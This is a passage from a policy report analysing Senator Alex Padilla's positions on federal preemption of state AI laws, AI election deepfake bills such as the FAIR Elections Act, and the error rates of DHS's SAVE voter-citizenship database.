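Supporters' most common argument is the cost of complying with many different state laws. Stanford researchers cited by CalMatters counted 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016. A company with customers nationwide has to track all of them, and a startup has fewer lawyers to do that than Google does. Some rules could also conflict. For example, one state could require chatbot companies to keep proof of every user's age while another required them to delete it. To comply with both, a company would have to run different systems in each state and reliably know which state each user was in.

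A related argument is that one state's legislators shouldn't decide for the whole country. California is such a large market that many companies will apply its rules nationwide instead of building a second product, so people in Ohio will live under rules written by legislators they can't vote out. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives interstate commerce to the federal government. This argument is better than the one about cost because it would hold even if every California rule were sensible and cheap to follow.

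Supporters of the moratorium also worry about China. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican who was undecided on the moratorium, said the United States should do nothing that might keep it from winning the AI race. A state law that delayed the training of new models might hurt the country's chances, but one that required labels on companion chatbots seems unlikely to.

State officials responded to most of this in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter of 23 June to Senate leaders. The signers included the attorneys general of California and Vermont, Padilla's and Welch's home states. They called fears of a patchwork overstated, because states copy each other's laws and regulators coordinate. Nearly 20 states had followed California in passing broad privacy laws, which the letter describes as remarkably consistent. They also pointed to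 federal medical and financial privacy laws, which set a minimum and let states go further. California had done so and still became one of the world's largest economies.

The signers had a stake in the outcome, because the moratorium would have taken away some of their own powers. Their privacy example shows that states can lead, since California passed the first law in 2002 requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and every state now has one. But it also shows a drawback of state laws, because a company with a national breach has to check more than 50 similar ones.

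Their strongest point was that Congress would preempt state laws without passing a federal law on the same subject, which they called "highly unusual." A coalition of 40 attorneys general from both parties had made the same objection in May, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*. The arguments about cost and California's influence are good reasons to have one national rule, but the moratorium would have lasted ten years without creating one.

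### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to find and challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, as MeriTalk reported. It also threatened to withhold some federal funds, including broadband money, from states with AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but not state child-safety laws. It did not exempt child-safety laws from the task force's challenges, so it did not rule out a lawsuit against SB 243.

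An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress authorized an agency to make. The task force must therefore sue over each law and persuade a judge that it is invalid. The state can keep enforcing the law in the meantime unless the judge orders it to stop. One obvious argument is that a state law burdens commerce in other states, but that has become difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold there, although nearly all of those farmers are in other states.

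The threat to funding could work faster. Because Congress controls federal spending, states can sue if the president adds conditions that Congress did not approve. But a legislature short of money might drop an AI bill to avoid the fight, without any court ruling on the conditions.

Padilla responded the same day in *Padilla Statement on Trump's Executive Order Undermining California's AI Leadership*, accusing the administration of "attacking state leadership and basic safeguards in one fell swoop". He argued that California had led the world in AI while adopting some of the country's strongest consumer protections. His office described the order as an attempt to block or undo all state regulation of the AI industry. That overstates the order's scope, since it targeted only state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

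As alternatives, Padilla proposed strengthening federal agencies, investing in research universities and developing more talent, "both American and foreign born". The last fits with his work on immigration. All three are reasonable ways to help American AI, and they respond to the worry about China better than attacking state laws does. However, they don't help a startup that has to follow dozens of different state laws, a problem Padilla didn't address. He also didn't propose federal consumer protections to go with the state ones.

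Padilla also cosponsored a bill to stop the order, the U.S. Senate's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), which Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the following week. It would prohibit the use of federal funds to implement, administer or enforce the order. That would leave the task force without a budget, but companies could still sue states themselves, and Congress could still preempt state laws later. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) noted that Democrats' opposition left Congress with the harder job of agreeing on its own plan.

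In his office's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026), Senator Peter Welch, another cosponsor, said the order threatened consumers by "tying states' hands". He wanted Congress to reverse it and then start on "commonsense policies at the federal level". Welch thus presented state laws as protection to keep while Congress worked on national rules. Padilla's December statement did not mention national rules.

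### Preemption proposals in 2026

The White House published a national AI policy framework in March 2026 and again asked Congress to preempt state laws. It argued that the framework could succeed only if applied uniformly nationwide, according to Maui Now. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the request came with proposals for federal policy.

Democrats answered with the GUARDRAILS Act, which Schatz introduced in the Senate and Don Beyer of Virginia in the House. According to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, the bill would repeal the December order and so prevent the administration from using it to withhold money from states. Maui Now did not list Padilla among the cosponsors, but that probably means little, because he had already signed on to Markey's bill, which has much the same aim.

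In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill far narrower than the moratorium. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes both provisions. The draft does not cover child safety, which Obernolte wants Congress to handle in separate bills. It does include sections on the safety of advanced models, so it would not simply leave a gap where it blocks state laws. Mollenkamp reported that Trahan drew significant criticism for the preemption clause.

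SB 243 would probably survive under this draft, because it governs how companies run chatbots already in use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, would be less likely to survive. The line between regulating use and regulating development is not always clear. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could claim the state was regulating development.

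This draft is a better test of Padilla's views than the moratorium was. It has sponsors from both parties, includes federal rules and leaves most consumer protection to the states, so neither of his June 2025 objections clearly applies to it. His 2025 statements don't show whether he would support it. He voted for the GUARD Act in committee, so he is willing to have federal rules for chatbots. He has also said he doesn't want California to go backward, which suggests he might prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed, like the one for medical privacy. He does not appear to have named a federal standard he would accept in place of state laws.

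Padilla may have to decide in 2027 whether to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Once Democrats take control of the Senate in January, they will be able to keep a preemption clause out of any reconciliation bill, and supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes to pass it in an ordinary bill.

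## AI in elections: deepfakes, false voting information and voter rolls

Padilla has backed detailed federal rules on AI in elections, though his statements on preemption included no such detail. He and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act on 11 July 2024 and reintroduced it in expanded form on 11 June 2026. Merkley is the lead sponsor, and Mazie Hirono, Sheldon Whitehouse and Peter Welch cosponsored both versions. The bill aims to stop AI-generated lies meant to keep people from voting, protect election workers from deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered media that falsely show a real person saying or doing something), and limit removals from voter rolls based on unreliable data.

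### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026) repeats the main provisions of the U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2024* (2024) almost word for word. The additions all concern federal data.

| Provision | 2024 | 2026 | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-generated false voting information | Yes | Yes | AI |
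| Ban on deepfakes used against election officials | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Limits on the data states use to remove voters | Yes | Yes | Data matching |
| Ban on federal checks of state voter records | No | Yes | Data matching |
| Right to sue the federal government over those checks | No | Yes | Data matching |
| Government study of such checks | No | Yes | Data matching |

In 2024 the bill's sponsors were worried about private activists. *Merkley, Padilla Lead New Legislation to Protect U.S. Elections* (2024), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, described groups that scraped public data and used software to challenge many voters' registrations at once. A supporter of the bill named one such tool, EagleAI. The bill's provision on voter removals would have blocked most of this by requiring states to rely on government data that the US attorney general had approved. But the provision never mentions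 AI, and it would apply equally to a list compiled by hand.

By 2026 the sponsors were mainly worried about a federal database. The 2024 text might not have stopped it, because the data comes from government agencies and the attorney general, a Trump appointee, could have approved it. The new ban on federal checks closes that gap.

### The ban on false voting information

The first ban covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video containing materially false information about the time, place or manner of a federal election, or about who may vote. A person violates it only if they knowingly distribute the material, know the information is false, and act with the purpose of "impeding or preventing" someone from voting.

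The second ban covers false depictions of election officials, including poll workers, volunteers and authorized observers. It applies only if the distributor knows the depiction is materially false and intends to intimidate or harass an official or to deter someone from voting. News organizations can show material covered by either ban if they make clear that it is false.

Limiting the bans to AI is a weakness. In their 2024 release, the sponsors cited robocalls in Texas in 2020 that told people voting would take place a day later than it did. Anyone who recorded that message in their own voice would not violate the FAIR Elections Act, although it would mislead voters just as much. A different Senate bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *Prohibition on deceptive communications regarding Federal elections*, would ban such lies in the 60 days before an election however people made them, and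 separately ban using AI to produce them.

### Testing the ban on the New Hampshire robocall

Just before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning it. *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, cites the call as a reason for the bill, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered it.

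The weakest part of a case against Kramer would be showing that the call's information about voting was false. He knew that Biden had not recorded the message, but the bill does not ban imitating a candidate. The recording would have to contain false information about voting itself, and Kramer would have to know it was false. The call told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". If that means that voting in the primary uses up a person's vote, it is false, and an experienced consultant would know it. But the call also argued that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Trump, so Kramer could say that he was giving bad tactical advice rather than false information.

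Intent would be easier to prove, since the whole message was about not voting. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI, but he could have had that motive and still intended to keep voters at home. His lawyers might have a stronger argument based on the bill's wording. The ban on deepfakes of officials covers an intent to "deter" voters, but the ban on false voting information does not, and persuading someone to stay home is arguably different from preventing them from voting.

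A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025. The state's voter suppression law is broader than the FAIR Elections Act, since it covers attempts to deter voters with misleading information. The defense argued that the primary was not real because the national Democratic Party refused to recognize it. A case under the FAIR Elections Act would be civil, with a lower standard of proof, but a defendant could make the same argument.

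The Federal Communications Commission had already fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FAIR Elections Act has no fines. Only the attorney general could enforce its AI bans, by asking a court to order the offender to stop. Kramer's calls had ended before a court could have acted. An order would be more useful against a video that was still spreading online.

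The bill does not cover the sponsors' other recent example, fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump, because Swift is not an election official and an endorsement is not information about how to cast a ballot.

### The Rules Committee's three bills

A bill on candidate deepfakes would have covered the robocall much more easily. In May 2024 the Rules Committee approved that bill and two others, all sponsored by its chair, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota:

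- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money.
- The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially created or altered, with an exception for minor edits such as cropping.
- The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have had federal agencies write voluntary guidelines for election offices on AI's uses and risks.

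Feiner (2024) reported for The Verge that the committee passed the guidelines bill 11-0 and the other two 9-2. Padilla almost certainly voted for all three. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that no Republican supported the two contested bills, so each would have needed the votes of all nine Democrats on the committee.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's top Republican, said the contested bills were too broad and covered speech that went beyond deepfakes. She also thought their definitions of AI were so vague that speakers could not tell whether they risked a penalty. Her best argument was that the candidate-deepfake bill would restrict unpaid political speech, which she said federal campaign finance law had not done in 50 years. A rule for paid ads mostly affects campaigns and professionals, but this bill could also apply to a person who posts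 a fake video of a senator for free. According to MeriTalk, the bill had exceptions for parody and satire, but someone has to decide what counts as parody, and that uncertainty may deter some speakers.

Fischer also said that elections were a matter for the states. A year later, Republicans who supported the moratorium took nearly the opposite view of state AI laws, and Democrats switched sides too.

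None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced the candidate-deepfake bill on 31 March 2025, and it went back to the Rules Committee. Congress Docket's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows no further action.

### Why a narrow ban may survive in court

California had already tried a broad ban. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. One banned people from distributing materially deceptive election content, including deepfakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an imitation of her voice, sued.

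Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He struck down the law on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites. Congress could write an exception to Section 230 but not to the First Amendment, so the free-speech ruling is the bigger problem for federal bills.

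A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. California's law failed partly because much legitimate political speech, including satire, is meant to harm a candidate's chances. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements have no First Amendment protection.

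Lies about how to vote are different because an election date is easy to check and nobody needs to misstate it to criticize a politician. More speech is also a poor remedy, because a voter who learns the right date after the election can no longer vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That remark did not decide the case, but it describes the FAIR Elections Act's first ban almost exactly.

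The ban on deepfakes of election officials is more vulnerable in court. A video mocking a secretary of state, an office Padilla once held, is political speech even if its maker wants to humiliate the official. The bill has no exception for satire, and "harass" could mean many things. A court might uphold the ban for threats and for deepfakes of officials telling people not to vote, but not for ridicule.

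Padilla takes free-speech objections to the NO FAKES Act seriously. The bill would give people a property right in their voice and likeness and make platforms remove unauthorized deepfakes. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026 by voice vote, so there is no record of how individual senators voted. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Padilla said the bill had "substantively and substantially improved", including on some free-expression concerns. He still wanted its obligations better tailored to the different businesses it would affect, such as music streaming services and video game developers.

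### The SAVE database

The federal database that worried the sponsors in 2026 is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It is separate from the SAVE America Act, a bill to require proof of citizenship from people registering to vote. For decades, agencies used SAVE to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election officials could use it too, but they had to pay for each search and supply an immigration number that voters do not give when they register.

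In 2025 the Trump administration made SAVE free, connected it to Social Security records and let states upload entire voter rolls. An official told activists that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in the Social Security data. If that doesn't show the voter to be a citizen, DHS searches other records. But many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security records may never change. DHS has better information in its own files but can't always find the number it needs to search them. The mistakes therefore mostly affect naturalized citizens.

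*Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, from Senator Alex Padilla's office, calls SAVE "notably riddled with errors" and says it was not designed to determine who can vote. How much an error matters depends on what a state does with the voters SAVE flags. Missouri told local officials to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. Texas had counties demand proof of citizenship and remove people who did not reply. A county clerk in Missouri found that one man on her list had registered at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from her staff.

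### The case for using it, and the error rates

Only citizens may vote in federal elections, but most states just ask people to swear that they are citizens. Officials of both parties have wanted a better way to check, and SAVE does find people who should not be registered. In Denton County, Texas, 14 flagged voters had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Such people may also need protection, because a noncitizen who votes after a clerk's mistake can face serious legal trouble. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Jane Nelson, then Texas's secretary of state, called SAVE "a critically important data set" in the same letter in which she questioned its accuracy.

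The error rates vary widely:

- In Travis County, Texas, officials investigated 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026).
- In Denton County, at least 12 of 84 flagged voters (14%) were citizens.
- Across 97 Texas counties that gave data to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, the figure was just over 5%.
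- In St. Louis County, Missouri, the list fell from 691 people to 133 after a review, which suggests that about 80% of the original flags were wrong.
- A broader examination put the figure at 22%, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026).

The Texas figures are minimums, because some citizens never answered the letters asking for proof. The St. Louis County figure comes from an early version of SAVE, before DHS added passport records, so it probably overstates the current problem.

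The Washington Times (2026) reported that, by DHS's own figures, SAVE was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% the year before. These figures measure how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, so they are little help in estimating how many flagged voters are citizens.

The government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). If 22% of those flags were wrong, they would include about 6,300 citizens, or roughly one in every 10,000 voters checked. That error rate is low for a screening tool but much too high for a system that suspends people's right to vote, because about one in five of the people affected would be eligible. These figures support using SAVE to decide which voters to investigate,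 but not to remove voters from the rolls.

### What the bill would do about it

The FAIR Elections Act goes much further than requiring an investigation. It would bar the federal government from comparing any of its information about a person with state or local information to check voting eligibility. That would end both bulk searches and single searches about one doubtful registration. Read literally, it might also stop the Social Security checks that states use to verify new registrations under a 2002 federal law. A better rule would let states search SAVE but require them to check their own records, contact the voter and keep the voter eligible in the meantime.

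The right to sue is narrower than the sponsors suggest. They say voters who lose their registration because of a federal check could sue the federal government. Under the text, anyone harmed by a banned check could sue, possibly even before losing their registration, but they could win only a declaration that the government broke the law or an order to stop, not money. The provision creates no right to sue the state, which controls the voter roll, so a voter might win against the federal government and still need the state to restore their registration.

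Later in June 2026, in a case brought by other plaintiffs, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the new version of SAVE, finding that it violated privacy and administrative law. The Supreme Court put that ruling on hold on 25 September, over the dissent of its three liberal justices, so states can use SAVE again while the case continues. The order probably had limited immediate effect on the November election, because federal law bars systematic removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election.

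Padilla had also received a whistleblower's account of a separate DHS search for unlawful voters. On 18 September, Senator Alex Padilla's office (2026) published a letter to California's attorney general alleging that staff had a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, and that they had to accept data the department admitted it had augmented with "supplemental magic". DHS says it is conducting the investigation "diligently and professionally".

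The 2024 version of the FAIR Elections Act expired with that Congress. The 2026 version went to the Rules Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it, so it will probably expire in early January 2027. The candidate-deepfake bill will probably expire then too. If Padilla becomes the committee's chair, he could put new versions of both on its agenda. They would still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and no Republican has cosponsored the FAIR Elections Act.
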